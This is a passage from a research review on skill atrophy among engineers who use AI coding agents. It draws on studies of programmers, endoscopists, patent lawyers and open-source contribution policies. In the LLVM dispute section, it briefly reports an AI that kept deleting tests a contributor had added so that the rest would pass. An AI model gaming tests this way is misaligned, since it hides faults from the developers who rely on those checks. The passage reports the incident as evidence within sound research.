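Yao could not observe AI use directly, which is the study's biggest weakness. Some of the results also fit the AI explanation poorly. If AI caused the change in practice, recent entrants should have pulled ahead of the earliest ones mainly on easy problems, where AI was most likely to be right the first time. But the two groups had similar first-attempt success on the easiest problems, and the gap was largest on fairly hard ones. People who started between 2019 and mid-2021, before either tool was available, also looked much like later entrants at the same career stage. Yao therefore describes the shift in practice without claiming that AI caused it.

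People could use AI during Codeforces contests, so a smaller rating gain might mean that someone used it badly during a contest. The comparison also leaves out users who stopped practicing, and finalists were more likely to stop than other users (43% versus 34%). When Yao loosened the activity requirement, AI-like practice was associated with smaller gains among finalists too.

The two main results also use different measures. The open-pool result compares how AI-like different people's practice was, while the ICPC result is based on how much each person's practice changed. In the open pool, people whose practice changed more did not gain noticeably less. The ICPC result relies on 67 recent entrants, each of whom shared a score with two teammates. Within that group alone, the association narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055).

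For engineers, the Codeforces record is modest evidence that a person's own attempts matter. It concerns slower improvement, as Yao did not look at whether people lost skills they already had.

### Endoscopists in Poland

The colonoscopy evidence bears more directly on skill atrophy because it includes experienced doctors. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen in real time. It recognizes images and does not generate text or code. The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

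Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers that introduced this kind of AI. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, when the doctors used AI for only some examinations. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

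Nobody randomly assigned the doctors or the patients. The patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, and the season or some other change at the centers could have affected the rate. The association remained after statistical adjustment, but adjustment can only correct for differences that the researchers measured. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of generative AI and human capability, notes that the design does not establish that AI caused a loss of skill.

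If the loss was real, regular unassisted practice did not prevent it. The doctors' detection rate fell even though they were still doing examinations without AI. The 648 later examinations averaged about 34 per doctor over three months, or between two and three a week.

One possible reason is that these examinations gave them little feedback. An endoscopist who overlooks an adenoma usually can't know it that day, whereas an engineer whose fix doesn't work often learns this from a failed test within minutes. Unassisted debugging may therefore preserve more skill than unassisted colonoscopy did. Unassisted code review is more like colonoscopy, because a reviewer who misses a bug may not hear about it for months.

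### A Norwegian trial that took the AI away

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in all. The table shows the share in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

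| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their average rate afterward was higher than at the start, but the three doctors with the lowest starting rates counted for less in that average because they performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each examination. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed. Neither group's rate changed significantly after the AI was removed.

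This result is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% interval of 0.76 to 1.12. For the Polish doctors, the ratio was 0.69, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.89. A fall of 11% to 24% in the odds would fit both intervals, although the two teams counted slightly different things. The evidence on the less experienced doctors is even weaker, because three of the seven did so few colonoscopies after the AI was removed.

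The Polish doctors also worked with and without AI in the same weeks, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. They cite research in which doctors' eyes traveled less when AI was marking polyps, so the Polish doctors may have carried a habit of searching less of the image into their work without AI.

The last phase was also a long stretch of unassisted practice, in which the six experienced doctors averaged about 174 colonoscopies each. If they were rusty for the first twenty and then recovered, the average for the whole phase would barely show it.

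An engineer who uses an agent every day is in much the same position as the Polish doctors. If her skill returns after a few weeks without the agent, she can let it decline somewhat and recover it before a planned change of job. But she won't have those weeks if the agent goes down during an outage and she has to find the fault that night.

Other colonoscopy studies also give reason to doubt that loss is inevitable. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after AI was introduced and, according to Pedersen and colleagues, found no decline in unassisted detection. Doctors with high detection rates improved faster. But doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results in later colonoscopies among doctors whose first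 training included AI, but the study covered only six endoscopists and used existing records.

### Patent lawyers after three months with AI

Unlike the colonoscopy studies, Autor and colleagues' three-month experiment with patent lawyers assigned AI use at random. The experiment included 133 lawyers from 11 US firms, according to Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*.

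The plan appears in the experiment's public registration, Autor's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025). A computer would assign twice as many lawyers to the AI group as to the control group. The AI group would get training and a specialized drafting tool for the test tasks and everyday work. In each round of tests, lawyers would write claims and a detailed description from an inventor's notes, then mark up two sample drafts. Expert raters who didn't know which lawyers had used AI would score the results.

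Drafts written with AI were better by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. The lawyers then reviewed a patent application without AI. *Human Advancement* (2026), from the newsletter The Signal, reports that the AI group did better on this task by 0.32 standard deviations overall and 0.45 among senior lawyers, who had at least seven years of experience according to Market Business News. Junior lawyers did not improve on average, but their results were more spread out in both directions.

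After using AI for three months, the senior lawyers were better at reviewing an application without it than colleagues who had worked as usual. This is the most encouraging result so far for experienced engineers, because such a review is a lot like checking an agent's code. The lawyer has to notice what somebody else got wrong or left out.

Two features of the experiment may have helped the lawyers. One is that they still did much of the work themselves. La Gaceta's *La IA puede acelerar el trabajo jurídico* reports that in the first round, by the lawyers' own estimates, AI saved about ten minutes on a task that otherwise took 112. By 90 days, the researchers could no longer tell whether AI saved any time. A coding agent that finishes a two-hour job in five minutes leaves its user far less to do.

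The other is that the lawyers may never have stopped working without AI. The registered plan was to introduce the tool for the firms' patent work for Google, so lawyers with other clients could have kept drafting for those clients without it. If they did, the experiment included an unknown amount of unassisted practice.

The result also calls for caution because only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed every stage, and those who found the tool useful may have been more willing to stay. Google paid for the experiment, six of its researchers helped write the paper, and no journal has reviewed it yet. Three months is a short time for an expert's skill to fade.

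### Support agents, accountants and chess players

Software failures occasionally create an unplanned test of unassisted work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied customer-support workers whose AI assistant sometimes stopped working. According to Yao's summary, workers who had used the assistant handled chats faster during these outages than they had before getting it. They had apparently learned something from its suggestions, although they had also spent more time in the job by then.

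By contrast, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) describe an accounting firm where relying on automated software eroded the accountants' expertise in tasks they were still responsible for.

In a longer comparison from chess, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) report that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. Yao points out that a chess computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to choose every move, and that players can't use one in competition. A coding agent, by contrast, usually writes the code for the programmer.

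People seem to have kept their skills best where they went on doing the central part of the task themselves. These jobs differ in too many other ways to prove that this was the reason, but the pattern agrees with the trials of tutors that give hints. It suggests that an engineer should use her unassisted hours to practice the work the agent has taken over. For example, if she still designs the system but the agent does all the debugging, she should practice debugging.

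### How often to practice

None of these records shows how many hours of practice are enough. Research on training has found that people tend to lose more of a skill the longer they go without using it. Mental procedures with many steps usually fade faster than continuous physical skills such as riding a bicycle. Skills tend to last longer when practice is spread over several weeks than when the same number of hours is done in one block. Relearning a skill is usually quicker than learning it the first time.

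Tracing a loss spike or recovering a failed cluster takes many mental steps, and some engineers need to do it only a few times a year. This suggests that those skills need scheduled practice more than everyday ones do. The US Federal Aviation Administration encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, so they keep the skill.

A rough calculation shows how the timing of practice might matter. Suppose an engineer loses 2 points of skill, on a 100-point scale, each week she doesn't practice, and a one-hour session restores half of what she has lost. If she practices weekly, she will eventually be 4 points below her best just before each session and 2 points below it just after. The other rows are calculated the same way.

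| Practice | Hours a year | Points below her best just before a session |
|---|---|---|
| Every four weeks | 13 | 16 |
| Weekly | 52 | 4 |
| Every workday | 260 | 0.8 |

Going from monthly to weekly practice takes 39 more hours a year and raises her lowest point by 12. Going from weekly to daily takes another 208 hours and adds about 3. Under these assumptions, weekly practice is the sensible choice.

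But the answer depends on the 2 points and the one half, which are invented. If she loses only half a point a week, monthly practice leaves her no more than 4 points below her best, and weekly practice may not be worth the trouble. If a session restores none of the lost skill, because she practices things she already does well or never learns what she got wrong, practicing more often won't help, and that may be what happened in Poland.

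The calculation also assumes that she does nothing relevant between sessions. An engineer with an agent still reads code and judges results every day, which may slow the loss. So an hour a week is a reasonable guess for an important skill that the agent has taken over completely. A shorter session every month or two might be enough for a skill she still partly uses. These are extrapolations from general findings about training, so a team that adopts them should test whether they work.

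What an engineer practices during the hour probably matters as much as when she practices. A useful session might start with a real failure that the agent has already solved. The engineer works from the original logs, writes down her diagnosis and tries a fix before reading what the agent did. She gets quick feedback on her attempt, and nobody has to wait for her to finish. She should also vary the failures, because repeating one familiar repair wouldn't prepare her for a new one.

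### Testing without AI

A periodic test without AI shows whether a skill is still there, while assisted work can completely hide its loss. Fan describes a study by Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problems it could solve. Their later scores rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones.

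Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they studied a subject. According to Fan, those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. Nobody can prepare for a surprise test, so it measures what people retain in ordinary conditions.

Testing alone may not preserve much skill. Yao says the AI-free contests restore "the signal, not the skill", because a contest can identify people who practiced properly without making anyone else do so. Tests might still help a little, since recalling an answer or fixing a bug under test conditions is itself practice, though once or twice a year is very little. People who know that a test is coming may also change how they work in the months before it. Yao's data can't show whether the contestants did this or whether the qualifying rounds selected people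 who already practiced well.

The incentive would probably be weaker at work. An ICPC medal helps people get jobs, so contestants have good reason to practice without AI. An engineer whose test has no consequences may not prepare at all. If the test affects her pay, she may prepare only for the kinds of fault she expects, and her score will then overstate how well she would handle an unfamiliar one.

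A short test also gives little information about one person. The invented engineer from earlier repaired eight of ten planted faults in January and five in July. The standard error of the difference is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 10) ≈ 0.20. The fall of 0.30 is only about one and a half times that, so even a drop this large could easily be luck.

If twenty engineers take the same tests and their average falls from eight to five, the standard error shrinks to about 0.045, and chance is no longer a good explanation. The July faults might still have been harder. To control for that, a team can prepare two sets of faults, give each set to half of the engineers in January, and swap the sets in July. These tests can reveal a large decline across a team, but they are too crude to rank individuals or detect a loss of a few points.

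Long-run records could also help a team decide how much practice it needs. The team could start with an hour of unassisted debugging a month, test everyone after six months and move to weekly sessions if the average score has dropped. Showing that practice caused any change in scores would require a randomized trial with far more people.

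## Surveys and interviews: who still practises without AI, and why

Some engineers have started practising without AI on their own initiative. Surveys and interviews can show roughly how common this is and why they do it, but not whether it preserves their skill, because someone who is losing a skill may not notice.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how they used Claude, and interviewed 53 of them. Survey respondents used Claude in 59% of their work on average. Debugging was the most common daily use, reported by 55%, so it may also be the skill that was losing the most practice. But more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work, so most were still closely involved in the rest.

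Some interviewees described what they had stopped learning. One used to explore every setting of a new tool and could then recall the details when talking with teammates. Now that person asks an AI how the tool works and has to ask again when the subject comes up. Another worried about no longer solving the easy version of a task, which used to prepare them for a harder version later.

One engineer occasionally solved a problem without Claude to stay sharp, even when Claude could certainly have solved it. Anthropic reports that "some engineers" do this, but doesn't say how many, how often, or with what kinds of problems.

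Others worked without Claude for reasons unrelated to practice. One didn't bother with it for tasks that would take less than ten minutes, and another was less likely to use it the more exciting a task was. Many kept high-level design for themselves. This unassisted work may include very little of the slow debugging that people were handing over to Claude.

The reason for practising also affects what to practise. One interviewee was less concerned with being able to do the work alone than with supervising Claude safely. That person might benefit more from looking for faults in finished code than from writing new functions by hand.

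### Engineers who see no need to practice

Several of their colleagues were not worried. One admitted to losing software engineering skills but no longer needed them, and thought they would come back if that changed. Relearning a skill is usually quicker than learning it the first time, but there is no time to relearn it during an outage.

Another said they had lost only less important skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code "very well". This may be true, but it is a self-assessment, and the pupils in the Turkish trial assessed themselves wrongly.

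Some interviewees compared the change to earlier ones in programming. One was glad to have learned to build linked lists, a basic data structure that modern languages provide ready-made, but didn't miss doing it. Another pointed out that most engineers lost a deep understanding of computer memory when they moved to higher-level languages. The comparison works best for tools that people rarely need to check, so it gets stronger as agents become more reliable. Programmers seldom inspect the machine code that a compiler produces, whereas Anthropic's staff were still checking much of what Claude wrote.

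Others thought AI had helped them learn, because they could test more ideas in the same time. In a survey of 28,945 developers by JetBrains, which makes code editors, 59% of regular AI users said they learned new technologies faster, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that only 1% of respondents relied on AI alone to learn, while 58% combined it with technical documentation.

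O'Reilly, a company that sells technical training, argues that developers spend the time they save with AI on learning. According to ITPro's *The challenge now is making sure the next generation*, use of O'Reilly's material on generative AI rose 89% in the UK in a year, while interest in programming fundamentals fell 74%. O'Reilly suggests that many developers now pick up the fundamentals on the job with AI's help, but interest would also have fallen if they had simply stopped learning them.

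The same person can also learn faster and lose skills. A backend engineer at Anthropic built a complex user interface with Claude and said it was far better than anything they could have made alone. The engineer may have learned something about interfaces while getting less practice at backend work.

### Who answered Anthropic's questions

Anthropic got 68 of its responses by posting the survey in internal Slack channels. It got the other 64 by messaging 207 people on 20 teams, 31% of whom replied. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond. People with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to take part.

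Even an exact count of who practices would therefore have been hard to interpret. Suppose 20 of the 64 people who replied to a direct message had said they practice without Claude. The share among all 207 could still be anywhere from 10% (20/207), if none of the other 143 practice, to 79% (163/207), if they all do.

Anthropic was surveying its own staff about its own product, and the responses were not anonymous. It acknowledges that staff may have exaggerated Claude's benefits. They may also have played down their worries, although several were frank about losing skills. The study was done more than a year ago, and newer models have come out since, so staff may now delegate much more. When Anthropic published the results in December 2025, it was considering changes to professional development and expected to share more concrete plans in 2026.

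### What the 59% in Stack Overflow's survey means

Avoiding AI seems to be common in a much larger survey, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), which has 30,903 responses from 169 countries. IT Brew's *How to prevent skill atrophy in the age of AI-assisted coding* reports that 59% of developers in the survey intentionally avoid AI at work or school, and that losing job skills was a top reason, at 17%.

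The 59% who intentionally avoid AI must include many developers who also use it. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 17.2% of developers don't use AI tools. If similar people answered both questions, at least 59 − 17 = 42% of respondents use AI but also intentionally avoid it, presumably for particular tasks or at particular times. The 59% could include both an engineer who keeps customer data out of a chatbot and one who writes code by hand every Friday.

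IT Brew also doesn't specify whether the 17% is a share of all respondents or only of those who avoid AI. If it is only of those who avoid AI, it equals about 10% of all respondents (0.17 × 59%). TechRadar also reports 17%, but as the share of developers who are concerned that AI may replace them. If both outlets are describing the same answer, some people who chose it may have been thinking about losing their jobs. The survey therefore suggests that at most about one developer in six avoids AI to protect their skills, and the true share could be much lower.

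Many of the 30,903 respondents also skipped the questions on AI. Stack Overflow counted 14,428 answers to its question about how favorably people view AI tools, and Libnanews' *Developers* gives 17,464 for the question about which AI tools they use. Our World in Data notes that respondents are not a random sample and that frequent users of Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. People who still visit a question-and-answer site for programmers may be more inclined to work things out themselves than people who have stopped.

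According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they already know, and 61% to debug. Only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot production systems. Many engineers therefore still get unassisted practice at operating live systems, but less at the coding they know best.

That practice may not last. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found that 37% of respondents used AI agents at work every day in April 2026, up from 14% in 2025. Academic researchers were slower to adopt them, at 28%.

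### Junior developers in Brazil

Junior developers, by contrast, are still acquiring the skills that Anthropic's senior engineers fear losing. In *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) analyzed interviews with 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. Most decided whether to use AI by asking themselves whether they could check the result. One used it only for things she already knew how to do, because otherwise she couldn't tell whether the answer was right.

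This is a sensible rule for avoiding mistakes. One developer let AI implement a business rule he hadn't mastered in a financial project, the client noticed the error, and the team had to undo the work. The rule also protects skill formation, because people make their own first attempts at anything new. But it gives them less practice at what they can already do, and those skills can atrophy, so they may need to set aside time to do familiar work themselves. The same developer did the opposite with libraries, writing the code himself if he already knew the library.

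The interviewees described four ways of protecting themselves:

- They review everything the AI produces before accepting it.
- They refuse to use AI without understanding what they are doing.
- They ask the AI for explanations and argue with its suggestions.
- They keep practicing outside AI-assisted work, through private study, exercises on sites such as LeetCode or tasks they choose to do by hand.

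These habits didn't depend on experience. An intern four months into the job and a developer with a year's experience both insisted on understanding why something works. The intern didn't use AI at work at all because, he said, other people can recognize its writing. He got plenty of unassisted practice as a result, though that wasn't his aim.

When Bastos and Ribeiro asked whether AI creates dependence, nearly all the interviewees said it does, and nearly all denied it had happened to them. One described colleagues as "hostage to a prompt" but saw no dependence in himself. These 13 people may have been more careful than most, or they may have become dependent without noticing. Interviews alone can't distinguish the two, because people would give the same answers in either case.

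There were two exceptions. One developer feared feeling lost in complex situations and thought he would never be as good as programmers who had trained without AI. An intern felt capable of anything with AI but not without it. The intern's admission is more informative than a denial, but it describes how he felt and doesn't measure his skill.

Bastos and Ribeiro recruited their 13 interviewees through personal contacts and LinkedIn, mostly in one region of Brazil, and one researcher did the analysis. The interviews are useful for finding out which habits and motives exist, but the sample is too small to estimate how common they are.

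### Pressure to use AI

Three of the Brazilian developers worked to deadlines or workload estimates that assumed they would use AI. This can work much like a requirement to use it, because anyone who spends a day on a task by hand falls behind. Bastos and Ribeiro did not report how much these three practised without AI, so the effect of the pressure is unknown.

Pressure to use AI can come from the industry rather than an employer. Marc Backes, a senior engineer quoted in Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026), said his manager wasn't pushing him to use AI, but he would be left behind if he didn't keep up with the industry. He also found the work less fulfilling because he now asks agents to do things he used to enjoy. Simon Willison, who founded the open-source project Datasette and has no manager, found his work much more fulfilling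 because he can complete projects that once needed a small team.

Enjoyment may be a more reliable reason to practise than fear of losing a skill. Someone who likes tracking down bugs is rewarded the same day, while someone who practises to avoid losing the skill may not know for years whether it was worth the effort.

### Personal routines and company time

The routines people report exercise different parts of hands-on skill.

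| Routine | Who reported it | What it exercises | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasionally solving a problem without AI | An engineer at Anthropic | The whole task, from diagnosis to fix | Hard problems, if the person picks easy ones |
| Doing exercises on sites such as LeetCode | Junior developers in Brazil | Writing short programs | Finding faults in a large system |
| Studying the AI's code, then changing one's own by hand | A junior developer in Brazil | Reading and editing code | Working out the solution first |
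| Keeping AI away from business rules | A junior developer in Brazil | Knowledge of the project | Skills used elsewhere in the code |

In IT Brew, Cassidy Williams of GitHub advises developers to open an editor and keep writing code. She considers it a warning sign when they can't answer questions about the code they produce. Ed Frederici, chief technology officer of the software company Appfire, suggests that employers watch for increases in defects and security incidents. Both measures reflect how developers perform with AI assistance, so they could stay low while a developer's own ability declines, or rise because the agent made a mistake.

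Some other routines would be easy to try. An engineer could attempt a task before prompting, which has more experimental support than most habits. She could also work without AI on one side project, where slow progress wouldn't delay anyone else. A whole day without AI would give her longer stretches of practice, but she might spend it on routine edits if no difficult bug came up.

She could also predict an agent's changes before reading them. Suppose she asks the agent to fix a training script that repeats examples after a restart. She writes down that the script probably doesn't save its place in the data, so the fix should add that to the checkpoint. If the agent has changed only the random seed, the examples will come in a different order but may still repeat. Her prediction, which takes about a minute to write, gives her a reason to question the fix.

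At Anthropic and in the Brazilian companies, the people who practised without AI did so by choice. The closest thing to an employer's rule came from a team leader in Brazil who disliked AI and made their own choice to teach a junior developer without it. Bastos and Ribeiro propose that future training programmes include AI-free exercises. Scheduled practice time would help most where deadlines assume AI use. An engineer who practises alone there looks slower than her colleagues, but nobody falls behind if the whole team practises at the same time.

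## Case reports: rules that people explain or reproduce agent output

Many open-source projects now have written rules about what people must understand before they submit AI-written code. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, collected 281 policies on AI contributions, mostly from the most popular projects on GitHub. Of these, 83.3% allow or encourage AI-written code. But 67.3% expect the contributor to do things such as review, test, understand or explain the change, and 43.4% hold the contributor accountable for it. One project, by contrast, tells contributors they don't need to understand every line.

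Most of these rules only require contributors to be ready to explain their code if a reviewer asks, whereas an explanation gate requires an explanation of every block. A contributor whose change raises no questions may therefore never have to explain anything.

### What four projects require

Four projects show the range of these rules: LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers; llama.cpp, a library for running language models; scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library; and PyTorch, a framework that many researchers use to train neural networks. PyTorch (2026) published a playbook for AI coding after its compiler team met in May.

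| Project | What contributors must do | Who enforces it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM | Read all AI output first and "be able to answer questions about their work" | Any maintainer | A standard reply asks for changes; if little improves, moderators can lock the conversation |
| llama.cpp | Be "able to explain any change to a reviewer without AI assistance" | Maintainers | They may close the pull request, and can ban people for automated submissions |
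| scikit-learn | "understand all changes and can explain them on request" | Maintainers | They may close fully automated submissions and block the account |
| PyTorch | Read every line, take responsibility for it and answer human questions personally | Not specified | Not specified |

LLVM contributors "must" read the AI's output, but only "should" be able to answer questions about it. LLVM's clearest rule about skill bans all AI use on issues labeled "good first issue", which the project sets aside so that newcomers can get to know the code. The Carpentries, an organization that teaches computing skills, also rejects AI solutions to such issues.

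LLVM's policy was still under review in January, when Kleckner (2026) reported positive feedback from the project's council in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*. An earlier draft, *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, encouraged newcomers to keep their first contributions below 150 added lines, not counting tests. The current policy gives no number and advises them to start with something small enough to understand fully. LLVM took some of its wording from a proposal by the Fedora project, and webpack, which makes a tool for packaging website code, has since adopted much of LLVM's. The number of projects with similar rules is therefore weak evidence of how well the rules work, because many of them copied the text before anyone had results.

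llama.cpp comes closest to requiring hands-on skill. Contributors must be able to debug AI-generated code independently. An older version of the rules went further and allowed AI to write code only if the contributor had designed the solution and "can implement it themselves". In a revision merged by June 2026, the maintainers kept the part about design and dropped the part about implementation.

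The project also asks coding agents to check that the user understands the problem, point to relevant code, let the user work out an approach, and go ahead only when confident that the user can explain the changes. In effect, the maintainers have written a learning mode for other people's agents. An earlier version of llama.cpp's *AGENTS.md* was stricter and asked agents to encourage users to find solutions themselves. scikit-learn's *contributing.rst* contains a similar note to AI tools, hidden from visitors to the web page. Like Claude Code's Learning style, these are only instructions to a model, and a user in a hurry can probably persuade the agent to ignore them.

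Some projects ask contributors to judge their own understanding. Contributors to CodeCarbon, a tool for estimating the carbon emissions of computing, label each pull request, using "AI-vibecoded" for changes whose logic they can't explain without going back to the AI's output. Autoware, a project that makes software for self-driving vehicles, has an *AI contribution policy* that treats a request for review as a claim to have read and understood the change. Both rules make contributors consider whether they understand the code, but developers are often wrong about that.

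### Rules at companies

PyTorch's playbook is the closest of these documents to a company rule, because the PyTorch team includes engineers at Meta. The playbook is, by its own description, half descriptive and half prescriptive, so only some of the team were already working this way.

One of its norms is that a person who writes a question deserves an answer from a person. Another is that reviewers should put their questions to an AI first and ask the author only about what remains unresolved. The second norm saves the author time, but it removes many of the easy questions that would have shown whether the author had read the code.

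The playbook has looser rules for experimental packages outside the main PyTorch code, where the team accepts code that nobody has read. A named person must still own the code and review its design. According to the playbook, that person can form a strong mental model of the system by asking factual questions about it. This may be enough to decide what to build next, but it gives the owner little practice writing or repairing code.

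The best-known company rule, attributed to Amazon, may not exist. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, recounts a Financial Times report that Amazon would make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon told Rogelberg that it has no such requirement, and in its own statement it calls reports of new approval requirements false. It says only one of the outages in question involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that one outage, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

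Even if Amazon had introduced the rule, it would have done little to preserve junior engineers' skills, because a senior engineer would have done the checking and the junior engineer wouldn't have had to explain anything.

### What the rules are for

Most of these rules exist to protect the project. Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, looked for the reasons behind the AI policies of 209 projects. Of the 42 that ban AI contributions, 34 cite the burden on maintainers, 33 cite code quality and 14 cite learning. Another 34 allow AI on the condition that contributors understand their changes, among other conditions, but only 12 of these explicitly mention learning as a reason. In total, 26 of the 76 restrictive projects, or about a third, cite learning. Robles and German chose projects for the variety of their views, so the share among all open-source projects could be quite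 different.

The expectation that people understand the code they submit also predates AI. ASWF, a foundation for open-source film software, expects contributors to understand and explain their submissions, and says there is "nothing new" about this. When people wrote their own code, they could meet the rule with almost no effort, because writing the code had taught them most of what a reviewer might ask about.

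A rule can build skill even if its makers had another purpose, but that purpose affects the rule's details. Five projects in Robles and German's study, including the terminal program Ghostty, let maintainers exempt trusted contributors from the restrictions. The exemption makes sense for protecting code quality, because these contributors have already shown good judgment. But it does nothing to prevent skill atrophy, since it exempts experienced contributors, who have established skills to lose.

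A few projects aim their rules at learners. Six reserve beginner issues for newcomers, and three, including the main Python project, apply stricter AI rules to people in mentoring programs such as Google Summer of Code. The maintainers of the programming language Zig, who ban AI contributions entirely, argue that reviewing someone's first change is an investment in a future colleague, and that the review teaches nobody if an AI wrote the change.

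### A dispute at LLVM

LLVM maintainers made the same complaint in *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality*, a thread on the project's forum where they discussed a recent graduate whose AI-assisted pull request had drawn more than 100 comments. One of the most active reviewers of Clang, LLVM's compiler for C and related languages, said the newcomers he used to help learned quickly and asked useful questions. Those he suspected of using AI understood their own changes less well, improved more slowly and were worse at pushing back when they disagreed. As a result, he and his colleagues had begun to neglect newcomers in general, including those who wrote their own code.

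The graduate said in his defense that he had written the first draft with AI but edited it heavily, and had spent days planning and reviewing before uploading anything. He had also noticed that the AI kept deleting tests he had added, to make the rest pass. He blamed the quality of the code on his own inexperience with compilers. Another participant answered that inexperience was a good reason to write the code himself. Someone else thought the pull request was a poor example of the problem, because the project had received far worse.

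LLVM's policy at the time already encouraged contributors to understand generated code well enough to answer questions about it. One participant thought the real problem was that people ignored the policy, and at least one experienced reviewer saw little sign that it was working. The reviewer's comparison is a personal impression, though, because he was guessing who had used AI and may have been more likely to suspect it when the code was bad.

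### Explanations that the AI writes

An agent that can write a change can usually explain it too. Robles and German point out that AI can now produce pull request descriptions, replies to reviewers' comments and revised code. A contributor could therefore satisfy a rule requiring written explanations by passing messages between the reviewer and the agent. One LLVM reviewer thought that if the contributor only did this, the reviewer might as well use the AI directly.

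The usual response is to ban AI-written communication. Hora and colleagues found such a ban in 27.8% of policies, many of which permit AI-written code. llama.cpp's maintainers "strictly" prohibit using AI to write pull request descriptions or reply to human reviewers in their *CONTRIBUTING.md*. They enforce this mostly by recognizing the style, which gets harder as models write better. The ban also doesn't stop contributors from paraphrasing the agent's explanation. Paraphrasing takes some understanding, so it is better than pasting, but a reviewer can't tell how much the contributor understands.

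Disclosure rules have a related weakness. One participant in the LLVM thread argued that reviewers will disregard poor code if they know an AI wrote it, which gives people a reason not to disclose it. Another expected most people to be honest if asked, and added that a formal rule would at least let reviewers stop dealing with anyone who lied.

### Oral defence

Answers to live questions are harder to fake, because the person has to respond within seconds and can't know the questions beforehand. None of the four projects requires a live conversation, and they normally review in writing. A team that works together could easily add a live conversation.

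Suppose an engineer submits an agent's change that makes a training job retry when it fails to save a checkpoint. On a short call, with the agent closed, a colleague might ask:

1. What happens if the save succeeded but the confirmation got lost?
2. What else could we have done instead of retrying, and why is this better?
3. If the job hangs next week, which line would you look at first?
4. Can you change the code now so that it gives up after ten minutes?

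She might be able to answer the second question from a memorized summary, but the first is about a case that the summary probably leaves out, and the third requires her to find her way around the code. Only the fourth tests hands-on skill, because she has to write something new. Without it, an oral defence mainly measures comprehension debt, as the explanation gate trial did.

The gate cut the failure rate on the later repair from 77% to 39%. An occasional request to explain code may not help as much, because participants had to explain code several times in one session and were tested immediately afterward.

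Calls also need a human who knows the code well enough to ask good questions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that the share of pull requests with any human review had fallen to 68% at one company. Random selection would keep the number of calls down. In a team of ten, one call a week would mean about five a year for each person, and everyone would have some reason to prepare because any change could be picked. An AI examiner, like the one that questions students about their programs, could do some of the questioning.

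An engineer who is nervous or working in a second language may understand the change and still explain it badly out loud. LLVM and The Carpentries both let people use AI to translate what they write, but doing so is awkward on a live call. Asking the person to point at lines and edit them helps, since it takes fewer words.

### Rerunning, reimplementing and predicting

Explanation suits code because a reviewer can read it. In research, agents also produce claims about results, which a person can check by reproducing them at three levels: rerunning the agent's code, reimplementing the experiment from its description, or deriving the expected result before looking at the actual one.

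Suppose an agent reports that changing the optimizer setting β₂ from 0.999 to 0.95 lowered a small language model's loss on unseen text from 3.20 to 3.15. The optimizer controls how far the model is adjusted at each training step.

A researcher first reruns the agent's code three times at each setting, with different random seeds. The average gain is again 0.05, and repeats of the same setting differ by only about 0.01, so the agent didn't invent the number or get lucky. Rerunning gives her practice in running an experiment and judging noise, but it can't reveal a mistake in the agent's script, because every run repeats it.

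She then reimplements the comparison from the agent's description, without opening its code. This time the gain is only 0.02. She traces the difference to a change the agent's description didn't mention: it had also lengthened the warm-up, the early period in which the learning rate rises, but only in the runs with the new setting. Reimplementing exercises most hands-on skills, since she has to write, run and debug the experiment herself. It is good at catching bugs and undisclosed changes, but a flaw in the described method would carry over into her version.

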